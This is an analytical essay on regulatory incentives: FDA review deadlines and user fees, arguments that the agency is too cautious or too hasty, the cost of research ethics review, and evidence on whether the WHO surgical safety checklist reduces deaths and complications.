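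Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year, but they don't conclude that the public is worse off. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried approval might do more good than harm by getting a useful drug to patients sooner. Even then, they say, it would make little sense to relax the standard only for drugs that happen to come up at the end of a year. They suggest spreading approvals more evenly, or reviewing some of the rushed drugs again before they go on sale.

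They argue that officials rush towards approval instead of refusal because the number of drugs approved is known immediately, while side effects may take years to emerge, and because patient groups and companies usually press for approval.

### What patients gained from speed

The fee programme also got useful drugs to patients earlier, and any judgment of the programme has to count that benefit. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that faster access was worth the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, where a life-year is one extra year of life for one person. They put the loss from unsafe drugs at no more than about 56,000 life-years. On these figures, the benefit of faster access was at least three times the harm from unsafe drugs.

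Philipson and colleagues calculated the life-years gained by estimating the economic gain from earlier sales and converting it into an equivalent amount of health, not by counting patients who lived longer. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, put the gain at $18 billion to $31 billion, which matches the life-years exactly if each is worth $100,000. This sum is a "social surplus", the combined gain to buyers and sellers, so part of it is drug company profit. That profit can pay for research into new drugs, but it doesn't represent extra years of life for patients who took the existing ones.

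Their estimate overstates the harm in some ways. Philipson and colleagues call it an extreme upper bound because they blamed the fee law for every withdrawal since it began and assumed that the withdrawn drugs had helped nobody. Philipson and Sun put the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the highest figure is $1.4 billion below the lowest estimate of the gain.

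But the bound covers only drugs that FDA withdrew. It leaves out injuries from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning, which are much of what Carpenter's studies measured. It also depends on how many people the withdrawn drugs hurt. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that the painkiller Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If a quarter of the people in the lower estimate died and each lost five years of life, Vioxx alone would account for 110,000 life-years, twice the bound.

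But a slower review might not have prevented those deaths. FDA approved Vioxx in 1999, and the results of the trial that first showed a clear excess of heart attacks were reported in 2000. The 56,000 figure could be higher than the harm that faster review caused, even though it isn't a true upper bound on the harm from the drugs.

Philipson and Carpenter may well both be right. Cutting reviews from 33 months to 19 could have brought large benefits even if rushing in the last few weeks before each deadline led to avoidable mistakes. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm. If so, it would be sensible to keep the faster reviews and look for a way to reduce the rush at the end.

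Philipson, Berndt and colleagues note in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), the journal version of the 2005 paper, that there was no agreed, evidence-based way to evaluate the FDA's safety record. Fifteen years after the fee law, Congress had annual figures on how fast the agency worked, but outside economists had to invent a method for judging whether the speed was worth it.

### The deadline, the money and the report

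The 1992 law introduced a deadline, new money and a yearly report together, and studies of its effects tend to treat the three as one change, though each could affect reviewers quite differently. Suppose a drug has reached its deadline and still carries $100 million of expected harm. Two more months of review would halve that harm but cost $20 million in delay, so society would gain $30 million overall.

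A reviewer held responsible for all of the harm and all of the delay would take the two months unless the penalty for missing the deadline were worth more than $30 million to the reviewer. A large enough penalty can therefore cause a rushed decision even when the record is complete. A reviewer held responsible for only a quarter of the harm would weigh a benefit of $12.5 million against a cost of $20 million, and would stop at the deadline even without a penalty. Better reporting of harm would give this second reviewer more reason to take the two months, but it might not be enough if the penalty were also large.

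The deadline is the best-supported explanation for the timing of approvals, because approvals moved when its date moved. A penalty at a fixed date also explains why approvals fall off afterwards, because a late drug counts as one missed decision whether the FDA takes another week or another year.

The effect of the money is harder to isolate. The threat of losing fees adds pressure to meet deadlines, but the fees also pay for reviewers, who can shorten a review without making it less thorough. FDA's main drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. The December surges suggest that regulators will bunch their decisions even when no money depends on the date, though a threat to the budget could well make the bunching worse.

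No one has tested the effect of the one-sided report on its own. The FDA has had to report on its deadlines since the fee programme began, so there is no period with the same deadlines and fees but a fuller report for comparison. The report probably adds to the pressure by putting every missed goal in front of Congress. But FDA officials have reasons to be careful regardless of the report, such as the blame they face for approving a dangerous drug. The evidence on drug approval is therefore mainly about deadlines. It is consistent with the theory that cost-only reporting makes reviews shallower, but doesn't establish it.

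### Staff losses and a faster track

In 2025 FDA had to meet its deadlines with fewer people. Its table of the most common causes of missed goals that year lists only the loss of staff. It had planned to hire 44 people with the fees but hired 17, because a government-wide hiring pause kept it from advertising jobs to outsiders. It postponed a workshop on drug manufacturing after the speakers lost their jobs or left. FDA gives other reasons for some missed dates. It published its five-year financial plan four months late, which it attributes to a commitment to accurate projections. It also missed its date for guidance on using Bayesian statistics in drug trials, partly because the health department had to clear the text.

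FDA did much better on its review goals. It writes that the remaining staff tried to take on the extra work and that some reviews ran late, but most of its on-time rates for 2025 were above 90 percent. These rates don't measure how closely the staff read applications. They are also early figures, since by the end of September FDA had decided only 4 of the year's 30 standard applications for new active ingredients.

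In June 2025 FDA announced a national priority voucher, which promises selected companies a decision within one to two months instead of the usual ten to twelve. The agency chooses drugs it considers important to national health priorities, and it may take longer if the data are inadequate or the review is unusually complex. The whole review could fit into the two-month window that Carpenter and colleagues studied. Having more staff work together on each application could make up for some of the lost time, but safety problems often take years to appear, so it is too early to compare these drugs with others.

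The current fee agreement ends in September 2027, and FDA started work on the next one with a public meeting in July 2025. When Congress decides whether to renew the fees, it could also require a yearly count of later withdrawals and black-box warnings, sorted by how close to the deadline FDA approved each drug. The count would cost little because FDA already has the approval dates and label changes. It would include harms that FDA missed when it approved a drug, but not harms that its reviews prevented.

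## Are drug regulators biased towards caution instead?

The deadline studies suggest that drug reviewers hurry when their review times are tracked. Many economists believe the FDA has the opposite fault. They think fear of public blame makes its staff slow and suspicious, and that patients die waiting for drugs that would have saved them.

The argument for this bias is that the victims of a bad approval are easier to identify than the victims of a delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, from a website by the economists Daniel Klein and Alex Tabarrok, describes a hypothetical boy called Tommy. If a newly approved drug kills him, reporters interview his parents and ask who approved it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctor will probably never know. Tabarrok says such patients are buried in an "invisible graveyard". Bad approvals also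 tend to be corrected, because injuries lead to complaints and then to a withdrawal, but nobody files an injury report about a good drug that never went on sale.

Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, recalls that in the early 1980s his team was ready to approve genetically engineered human insulin after four months of review. The average review then took more than two and a half years. His supervisor found the data compelling but refused to sign. He told Miller to think "how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly" if anything went wrong. Despite this fear, the delay was short, and the FDA approved the insulin about five months after the company applied.

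Econlib, an economics website, repeated the argument in 2026, writing that a reviewer who holds a drug for two more years "faces no accountability" for any deaths this causes. That is largely true of the deaths, but delays have counted against the agency since 1992 because it has to report them to Congress.

### The drug lag

The *drug lag* is the extra time Americans wait for medicines that patients in other countries already have. Critics began complaining about it after 1962, when Congress required companies to prove that a new drug is effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA more control over human trials.

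Sam Peltzman, a University of Chicago economist, published the best-known study of that law in 1973. He used the market's behaviour before 1962 to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, then compared the prediction with the actual number. The Heritage Foundation's *The Drug Regulation Act* summarises his 1974 book as finding that the law cut the flow of new drugs by about 60 percent and delayed marketing by two years or more.

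Having fewer drugs is no loss if the missing ones would have been useless. Peltzman thought companies had sold few useless drugs even before the law. The FDA disagreed, and by 1974 it had removed more than 700 older products because nobody could show they worked.

Alexander Schmidt, the FDA commissioner, gave that figure to two Senate subcommittees in August 1974, in a hearing published as the U.S. Senate's *Examination of the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1973-74* (1974). He argued that the number of new drugs had begun to fall in the late 1950s, before the law, and had also fallen in England, France and Germany. FDA staff had graded each new drug by how much it improved on existing treatments. Drugs that offered a modest or important gain had arrived at a steady rate since the mid-1950s, so most of the fall was in drugs that added little. Of the 590 drugs that companies had introduced in five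 other countries but that Americans couldn't buy, Schmidt knew of only one, a treatment for a bone disease, that was a breakthrough with no equally good American alternative.

Both sides' evidence has weaknesses. The FDA was evaluating its own performance, and an American law could have reduced drug development everywhere, because the same large companies sold in all these countries. Schmidt also conceded that the slowdown was somewhat greater in the United States and that some of the missing drugs offered real but modest gains. Peltzman's method counts the effects of anything else that changed after 1962, such as doctors' and patients' growing wariness of new drugs, as effects of the law.

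Peltzman's numbers, even if correct, don't show that reviewers feared blame. Proving that a drug works takes years of trials, and reviewers with no fear of blame would still have had to wait for the results.

### Fear of hearings

Schmidt gave better evidence of fear in a speech in October 1974. He said he couldn't find a single case where a congressional committee had investigated the FDA for failing to approve a drug, while hearings that criticised approvals were too frequent to count. He said the message to his staff could not be clearer. Critics of the FDA have quoted the speech ever since.

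This fits Schmidt's testimony two months earlier, when he told the senators that if a decision was difficult, "we will knowingly err in the direction of assuring safety". Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drug bureau, said it was stupid to think that he or his colleagues wanted "another thalidomide weighing on our consciences". Thalidomide was a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in Europe and elsewhere.

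But the same hearing also contains evidence of pressure to approve drugs. The day before, ten FDA employees and one former employee had testified under subpoena. Senator Edward Kennedy summarised their evidence as showing that nobody overturned their recommendations to approve, and that their superiors questioned their judgment only when they recommended refusal. All eleven said that the agency had moved them out of their fields of expertise. Crout denied that the FDA treated the two kinds of recommendation differently, at least in the previous two years. He did say that an approval letter was easy to write but a refusal letter was demanding, because it had to list every fault and the company could challenge it in court. He added that in the 1960s junior officials could sign refusals, and companies often appealed to the commissioner.

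The subcommittee had chosen these witnesses after weeks of reading FDA files, so they may not have been typical. But if they were right, managers who feared a public disaster were supervising reviewers who feared saying no. The reviewers' position resembles Prendergast's model, in which only refused applicants complain.

Schmidt's remark about hearings was also slightly oversimplified. Kennedy had opened the August hearing by describing critics on both sides, including those who thought the agency's "go slow policies" deprived Americans of treatments. Schmidt evidently took that criticism seriously, because he told the senators that the FDA had halved its backlog of overdue applications to 13 in a year.

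Since then, Congress has begun to complain about delay. Pink Sheet's *Hill Hearing Casts Spotlight On FDA Drug Approval Process* describes a hearing where Janet Woodcock defended the agency against the charge that its reviews were too slow. FDAnews' *Aggressive 'Culture of Approval' Harms FDA Drug Review Process, Witnesses Say* covers another, where a former employee said that supervisors ignored safety warnings to rush drugs to market. Patients can complain too, as AIDS activists did in 1988 when they surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster approvals. Even *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* treats AIDS as an exception. In 2026, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Makary Must Go* attacked the agency's commissioner for slow approvals and for refusing nearly 30 percent of new drugs.

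An agency can be too fast with one drug and too slow with another, so Citeline's *Memo To US FDA* sensibly rejects the idea that an agency accused of both faults must have the balance about right.

### How strict should the standard be?

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat tried to calculate for which diseases the FDA is too cautious in approving drugs. In a typical trial, one group takes the new drug and another takes a placebo or an existing treatment. By convention, the drug passes only if a useless drug would have had at most a 2.5 percent chance of doing as well. A stricter limit keeps out more useless drugs, but it also rejects more good ones unless the trial is larger, which takes longer.

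An earlier version, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, sets out the method in full. The drug either works or does nothing except cause side effects, and each is equally likely. The expected harm is then

½·(N·c₁·α + N·c₂·β + n·c₁ + γ·n·N·c₂)

N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each group of the trial. The chance of approving a useless drug is α, and the chance of rejecting a good one is β. The harm per patient is c₁ from side effects and c₂ from the disease. The third term is the harm to volunteers who take a useless drug during the trial. The last term is the harm to everyone who waits for a good drug while the trial recruits, with γ set at 0.00004 for each extra patient per group. The best trial has the n and α that make the total smallest.

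Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated c₂ from national figures on death and disability. For each disease, they added the number of deaths to the severity-weighted years people lived with disability, then divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. They set the harm from side effects at 0.07 for every disease.

| Disease | Harm per patient (c₂) | Best limit on α | Patients per group |
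|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual limit of 2.5 percent is therefore much too strict for pancreatic cancer and too lax for prostate cancer, where it is about twice what it should be. The 2019 article gives similar ranges, 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer. The difference makes sense because someone with a few months to live loses much more by missing a good drug than by trying a useless one.

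The equal odds and the single side-effect cost are both questionable, but they can be varied. For a trial of fixed size, the best pass mark, measured in standard errors, is

m/2 + (1/m)·ln(p₀c₁/p₁c₂)

where p₀ and p₁ are the chances that the drug is useless and that it works, and m is the score that a working drug would get on average. In the pancreatic cancer trial, m is about 2.8. If three-quarters of the drugs were useless instead of half, the best limit would fall from about 28 percent to 16 percent. If side effects were also five times as harmful, as they might be with a toxic cancer drug, it would fall to about 6 percent. To justify 2.5 percent with the original side-effect cost, only about one drug in fifty could work. The claim that the standard is too strict for pancreatic cancer therefore seems fairly secure, although the exact figure does not.

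It is less clear that the FDA is too cautious overall. The best limit is above 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases in the 2015 paper, but the other five, which include diabetes, breast cancer and chronic lung disease, account for about three-quarters of all the cases. A report from the Mercatus Center cites the paper to support its claim that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious. But fear of blame should make a regulator too strict about nearly everything, and by the paper's calculation the standard is too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. Habit explains this pattern better, since Montazerhodjat and Lo say the usual error rates came from industries such as manufacturing, where the severity of disease was irrelevant.

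The calculation also assumes that the FDA always follows the convention, but the agency has ways around it. Its accelerated approval programme lets companies rely on early signs of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and do further studies later. According to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Innovation Politics at the FDA* (2026), cancer drugs account for 60 percent of these approvals. The Manhattan Institute's *Slow, Costly Clinical Trials Drag Down Biomedical Breakthroughs* says the programme has brought drugs for other diseases to patients about 4.5 years sooner, but that companies only occasionally complete the follow-up studies on cancer drugs, so many drugs of doubtful value stay on sale.

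The FDA could adopt something like the disease-by-disease method, since its draft guidance allows Bayesian statistics as the main evidence that a drug works. However, the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) expresses some disappointment that the first approach in the draft still sets the pass mark by the chance of approving a useless drug.

### Lives lost to ethics review

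Simon Whitney and Carl Schneider made a similar case against research ethics boards in 2011. Their example was ISIS-2, a large international trial from the 1980s, which found that aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug saved the lives of heart attack patients. British doctors recruited about 6,000 patients and American doctors only 400. British doctors could get consent by briefly mentioning the research, whereas American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. If the Americans had recruited as many patients each month as the British, the trial would have ended eight months earlier.

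*Is research ethics regulation really killing people?* (Hunter, 2015) sets out the calculation. About 19,600 American patients a month could have had the treatment. It cut their risk of death by about 5.6 percentage points, and its use eventually rose by 75 percentage points. Multiplying these figures together, and then by eight months, gives about 6,500 deaths.

The eight-month delay is the weakest part of the argument. It came from slow recruitment rather than board review, and Whitney and Schneider attribute the slow recruitment to the consent form. Other differences between British and American medicine may explain some of the gap, and Whitney and Schneider accept that they can't prove how much of the delay the form caused. Hunter adds that doctors should ask for proper consent whether or not a regulator makes them. He is probably right about consent in general, but a form can be longer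 than proper consent requires, and any deaths caused by the extra length would still be a harm of the rule.

The sum also counts the whole later rise in use of the clot-dissolving drug as an effect of ISIS-2. An Italian trial published in 1986, two years before ISIS-2, had found that the same drug saved lives, so many doctors would probably have adopted it anyway.

Hunter's other objections are less convincing. He points out that delaying a trial causes no deaths if the treatment turns out not to work. This lowers the average number of deaths per delayed trial, but not the number caused by delaying the trials that succeed. He also argues that researchers work on something else while they wait, so the amount of research stays about the same. But if a trial of a life-saving treatment starts two months late, its result still arrives late, and some patients will miss the treatment.

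Hunter reports that applications in New South Wales spent an average of 77 days in review in 2012, 45 with the committee and 32 with the researchers. If ISIS-2 had lost 77 days instead of eight months, the same calculation would give about 2,100 deaths. That is still many deaths, but few trials find such a large benefit for such a common disease, as Whitney and Schneider acknowledge.

They also say that a full analysis should count the lives ethics review saves, which they did not try to do. Hunter's best evidence of benefit is a study of committees' decision letters, and most of the harms it identified were minor. Silberman and Kahn (2011) found in *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards* that no national system collected evidence on how review affects research. The one clear burden they identified was making several local boards review the same study. Removing the duplicate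 reviews would probably save time at little risk, and we can conclude this without counting the deaths that review causes or prevents.

### How thalidomide became visible

Frances Kelsey had been at the FDA for about a month when an American company applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Under the law at the time, the company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Kelsey objected repeatedly because she thought the safety data were poor. Early in 1961 she read a British report that the drug could damage nerves, and then asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. The company complained to her superiors.

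In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and its German maker took it off the market. The American company withdrew its application the following March. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States, where the company had given out samples for testing, which it could do without approval. President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, and Congress passed the 1962 law that autumn.

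Almost nobody disputes that Kelsey's objections to thalidomide averted harm in the United States, because other countries allowed the drug to be sold. West Germany had less than a third of the American population and thousands of affected babies. If every regulator had objected as Kelsey did, no one would have learned what the drug does to a fetus, and the only recorded effect of her objections would be a 14-month delay to a popular sedative.

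Kelsey was also somewhat lucky. She was right that the data were inadequate, but she didn't know about the birth defects when she first objected. Thalidomide is an easier case than most. According to a Cato Institute article, it was only a sedative, so Americans lost little by going without it, whereas any drug powerful enough to be useful carries some risk. One famous success can't show that the FDA's delays are worthwhile on average.

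Thalidomide does fit the critics' account of blame, since the victims were easy to recognise. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes an earlier disaster that had the same effect. A syrup killed more than a hundred people in 1937, newspapers printed photographs of the dead, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe.

But some patients harmed by approved drugs can't be identified. Schmidt told the senators about diethylstilbestrol, which doctors gave to pregnant women in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent miscarriage. It didn't work, and in 1971 researchers found that it caused vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters 15 to 20 years later. They could make the connection because that cancer is very rare in young women. If a drug slightly raises the risk of an ordinary heart attack, no family can tell whether it killed their relative.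 The harm from approved drugs is therefore partly invisible too, and fear of blame protects patients from this hidden harm much less well than it protected babies from thalidomide.

### Blame and reporting together

Blame and formal reporting can push the same reviewer in opposite directions. Newspapers and senators mostly blame reviewers for missing traceable harms, which encourages the long reviews in the reverse case of the review-depth model. Reporting on deadlines discourages lateness, and so encourages shorter reviews. The two pressures won't necessarily cancel out, because a scandal can make an agency more cautious for a few years, while the deadline report comes out every year.

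Because a refusal counts as meeting the deadline, a frightened reviewer can meet it and avoid blame by refusing a good drug on the last day. Patients may then wait another year for the drug. The high rate of refusals that the Taxpayers Protection Alliance complains about would fit this pattern, but weaker applications would explain it just as well.

Reporting late decisions doesn't address the critics' objection either, because it leaves out the patients harmed by waiting. People who worry about this "invisible graveyard" should want those patients counted.

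### Which pressure is stronger?

Researchers could test this with borderline decisions, by following what happened to patients abroad who took drugs that the FDA had refused or delayed. If nearly all the drugs proved safe and useful, the FDA was too cautious about them. If many turned out like thalidomide, the caution was justified. Researchers would also need to follow the drugs that the FDA narrowly approved, and to weigh lives instead of counting drugs, since one disaster can outweigh many small delays.

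That would show whether the FDA leans towards caution or speed, but not why. To find the cause, researchers could compare how it reacts to different shocks. If blame is the stronger force, reviews of unrelated drugs should slow down after a scandal. If deadlines are stronger, decisions should move when the deadlines move, as they did after 1997, and a scandal should make little difference. Researchers could also use personnel records to check whether staff who approved a drug that later proved disastrous did worse in their careers than staff who held up a drug that later proved valuable, and whether the transfers that Kennedy's witnesses described were common.

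The argument that the FDA was too cautious is strongest for the years 1962 to 1992, when the agency had no firm deadlines and its own commissioner described the fear behind this caution. The large gains that Philipson and colleagues attribute to faster reviews after 1992 also suggest that earlier reviews were too slow. The argument is weaker for the years since, because deadlines now push the agency away from caution.

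The pressure towards caution is weaker still at agencies whose mistakes rarely make the news. Few reporters will trace a damaged marsh to a hurried environmental assessment, so the officials who wrote it have little blame to fear. The yearly list of late reviews may be the only measure of their work that Congress sees.

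## What do hospitals record about surgical checklists?

Nobody could measure how much harm a slower drug review would have prevented. The evidence is better for surgery, because researchers have compared deaths and complications before and after hospitals introduced a short safety checklist.

The World Health Organization (WHO) launched its 19-item Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through it aloud at three pauses. At the *sign-in*, before anaesthesia, staff confirm who the patient is and which operation is planned, and ask about allergies and breathing problems. At the *time-out*, just before the surgeon cuts, all team members introduce themselves, repeat the patient's name and the site of the operation, and say what could go wrong. At the *sign-out*, before the patient leaves the operating theatre, the team confirms that it has counted the needles and sponges and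 labelled any specimens. Many hospitals adapt the list to their own work.

### Start times, turnover times and delay codes

US managers time operations closely. AORN, an association of theatre nurses, explains in *Reducing First-Case Start Time Delays* (2025) that a late first case delays every patient after it and can lead to cancellations. AORN's *Perioperative Efficiency Tool Kit Webinar* defines an operation as late if the patient enters the theatre even slightly after the scheduled time, and turnover time as the time between one patient leaving the room and the next arriving. AORN adds that hospitals have to balance short turnovers against patient safety.

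In *Operating Room Delays*, Van Winkle, Champagne and colleagues examined the records of 2,123 operations at a teaching hospital in the southeastern United States in the second half of 2014. About 61 percent had started at least a minute late. For each late start, staff were supposed to choose one of six types of delay and one of 69 reasons, and could add a comment.

None of the 69 reasons was "checklist" or "error caught", but several describe problems that a check before surgery is meant to find. In 85 of the late operations, the reason was a missing or incomplete consent form, which staff almost always classed as a surgeon's delay. Other reasons included an unmarked operation site, a patient who had eaten when they shouldn't have, and abnormal laboratory results. So if a nurse notices that a consent form is missing, the hospital records a delay and usually attributes it to the surgeon.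 The code doesn't distinguish a clerical slip from a case where the patient had agreed to a different operation.

This way of recording delays can still help patients, because it gives surgeons a reason to finish the paperwork early, and a team that has its forms and test results ready has fewer errors to catch. *Improving Operating Room Efficiency* describes a project at a medical centre with 26 theatres, where managers assigned each delay to an "owner" and improved how staff prepared patients. The share of first cases that started on time rose from 49 percent in October 2011 to a peak of 92 percent in June 2013, then fell to 78 percent through 2014.

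Even the figures on delay are less reliable than they look. At Van Winkle's hospital, the reason for delay was "other" or left blank for nearly a quarter of the late operations. Staff had also entered a delay type for 98 percent of the operations that started on time, apparently because they used the field to note any concern. The American College of Surgeons describes a centre where the reason recorded for some late cases was "No Delay", because the software had never prompted staff to enter the actual reason.

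How much of the checklist's time counts as delay depends on how the hospital defines the start of an operation. If the operation starts when the patient enters the room, the sign-in and time-out usually come afterwards and can't make it late. But *First Case On-Time Starts Measured by Incision On-Time and No Grace Period* (2019) describes a hospital that redefined the start as the first cut. Under that definition, every minute spent on either check counts against the team.

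Hospitals usually record the checklist itself as completed or not completed. The Joint Commission, the main body that accredits US hospitals, requires them to document that the time-out took place but lets them decide how much to write. A hospital that only ticks a box makes the same entry whether the team found nothing or stopped a surgeon from operating on the wrong knee. The box therefore shows whether someone said the check was done, but not its cost or any harm it prevented.

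Staff can report a caught error through a separate near-miss system. *Can the surgical checklist reduce the risk of wrong site surgery* used reports from one such system in England and Wales. Reviewers found 133 wrong-site incidents in orthopaedics from 2008. Twelve had harmed a patient and 121 were near misses. The reviewers judged that the checklist could have prevented 10 of the 12 harmful incidents but only 18 of the near misses. These figures are opinions based on written reports, not a count of errors the checklist caught.

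### How long does the checklist take?

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, timed the checklist's three pauses in video recordings of 45 gynaecological operations in Copenhagen. The median sign-in took 1.8 minutes, and the median time-out and sign-out took 0.7 minutes each. These medians add up to about 3.2 minutes, or 2 percent of the median time the patient spent in theatre. Some sign-ins took almost 12 minutes, though staff were often doing other work at the same time.

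Van Winkle and colleagues cite an estimate that a minute of delay costs about $20, so 3.2 minutes would cost about $64 per operation. The true cost of a complete checklist could be higher, because the Copenhagen teams said fewer than half of the items aloud, or lower, because some of the pauses overlapped with work that had to be done anyway.

For comparison, the median delay at Van Winkle's hospital was 36 minutes, and the most common specific reason was that no bed was free for the patient after surgery. A manager who wants theatres to run on time would gain little from shortening the checklist.

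### Deaths and complications

Haynes and colleagues published the first large study in 2009. They compared patients before and after the checklist was introduced at eight hospitals, in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, Ifakara, London and Seattle. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* reports that complications fell from 11 to 7 percent and deaths from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks.

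Later studies have been less consistent.

| Place | Comparison | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cities | Before and after | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
| Ontario, 101 hospitals | Before and after | 0.71% to 0.65%, not significant | 3.86% to 3.82%, not significant |
| Norway, two hospitals | Departments started in random order | 1.6% to 1.0%, not significant | 19.9% to 12.4% |
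| Scotland, all acute hospitals | Trend from 2000 to 2014, with patients who had no operation for comparison | 0.76% to 0.46% | Not measured |

The Ontario figures come from *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014). The province announced that hospitals would have to report publicly how often they used a checklist, starting in July 2010, and 37 of the 101 hospitals introduced one in April 2010. The paper compares about 109,000 operations from a three-month period before the checklist with 106,000 from a three-month period after it. Unplanned returns to theatre fell slightly, but blood clots in deep veins became more common, and no group of patients had a significant fall in deaths.

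The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, even though the result wasn't significant. The adjusted odds of death were 0.91 times what they had been, with a confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. These figures are consistent with a fall of 10 or even 20 percent, but they are hard to reconcile with the near-halving of deaths in the eight cities.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals. Five surgical specialties started using the checklist one at a time, three to four weeks apart, in random order. Some were still working without it after others had started, which makes it harder to mistake a general improvement in surgery for an effect of the checklist.

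The trial's headline complication rate after the change is 11.5 percent, but it covers only the 2,263 operations in which staff completed all three parts of the checklist. Leaving out the other 820 weakens the randomisation, because staff may have skipped steps for the sickest patients. Haugen and colleagues also report a reduction of 7.5 percentage points across all 3,083 operations, which gives the 12.4 percent in the table.

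These two figures imply a complication rate of about 15 percent in the 820 operations with an incomplete checklist. That is still well below the earlier 19.9 percent, so either an incomplete checklist is better than none or something else was improving too. Orthopaedics had also risen from a third of cases to more than half, but the effect remained after Haugen and colleagues adjusted for the mix of operations. The surgeons and ward doctors who recorded the complications almost certainly knew about the checklist, but the researchers didn't tell clinicians which outcomes they were measuring.

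Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national safety programme. In *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues studied 6.8 million hospital admissions that involved an operation. Deaths had barely changed before 2008, then fell quickly while hospitals were adopting the checklist. By 2014 the death rate was about 37 percent lower than it would have been on the earlier trend. Patients who had no operation saw no such improvement. Ramsay and colleagues accept that they can't prove the checklist was the cause, since the same programme also worked to reduce surgical infections and blood clots. Haynes led the eight-city study, and another of the researchers, Atul Gawande, is a surgeon who helped to develop the checklist.

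Ramsay and colleagues also cite a voluntary programme in South Carolina, where deaths fell by 22 percent in the hospitals that completed it. Those hospitals chose to take part and stayed to the end, so they may have been improving anyway.

More recent publications add little to this evidence. *Transforming surgical care and safety*, a 2025 review covering poorer countries, and *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery*, from 2026, both favour the checklist. But both are narrative reviews, which only summarise earlier studies.

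Even a small benefit would justify a check that costs $64 an operation. At that price, the Norwegian result works out at roughly $850 for each patient spared a complication. If the small fall in deaths in Ontario was real, the checklist averted one death in about 1,700 operations, at a cost of roughly $107,000. If the checklist took twice as long, both costs would still be low by the usual standards of medicine. These estimates combine a Danish figure for the time the checklist takes with an American price for that time, and the fall in Ontario may be due to chance, but a hospital's delay record doesn't contain the data needed to make even estimates like these.

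### Why the results differ

Some of the difference comes from who the patients were and what the researchers counted. More than 60 percent of the Ontario operations were on patients who went home without being admitted, and a fifth were eye operations. Few such patients die, with or without a checklist. The Norwegian trial counted both minor and major complications, whereas Urbach and colleagues relied on administrative records, which they admit can miss changes in complications.

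The early results may also have overstated the checklist's effect. Urbach and colleagues point out that staff often work more carefully when they know researchers are studying them, and that hospitals with good results are more likely to publish. Most of the other studies that found large effects had added team training or used a much broader checklist. One broader checklist, the Dutch SURPASS system, covers the patient's whole hospital stay. *Safety in the operating room during orthopedic trauma surgery* reports that the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when hospitals introduced it.

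Many researchers think the main difference between Scotland and Ontario is how well each introduced the checklist. Scotland trained staff, held national meetings twice a year and let hospitals adapt the list. Ontario required no formal team training, although 97 of its 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. Urbach told HospiMedica, in *Surgical Checklists Less Effective Than Previously Assumed*, that a mandate may not work as well as a programme that hospitals choose. Yet in Urbach's data, hospitals that adopted the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than those that waited.

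It would help to know whether patients do better when staff complete the whole checklist. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff completed it for only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death for those patients fell sharply, to 0.23 times the earlier level according to Urbach and colleagues and 0.44 times according to *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*. The odds didn't fall for patients whose checklist was incomplete.

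That comparison is badly biased, as Urbach and colleagues recognise. Suppose the checklist has no effect on deaths. Nine in ten operations are planned and carry a 0.2 percent risk of death, while the rest are emergencies with a 4.5 percent risk, close to Ontario's figure. Staff complete the checklist for 90 percent of planned operations but only 60 percent of emergencies, because they are in a hurry. The death rate would then be about 0.5 percent with a complete checklist and 1.5 percent with an incomplete one, so completing the checklist would seem to cut deaths by two-thirds.

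The checklist probably prevents some harm when a hospital introduces it with training, though less than the eight-city study suggested. There is much weaker evidence that it helps when a government simply orders hospitals to use it.

### Ticked boxes and spoken checks

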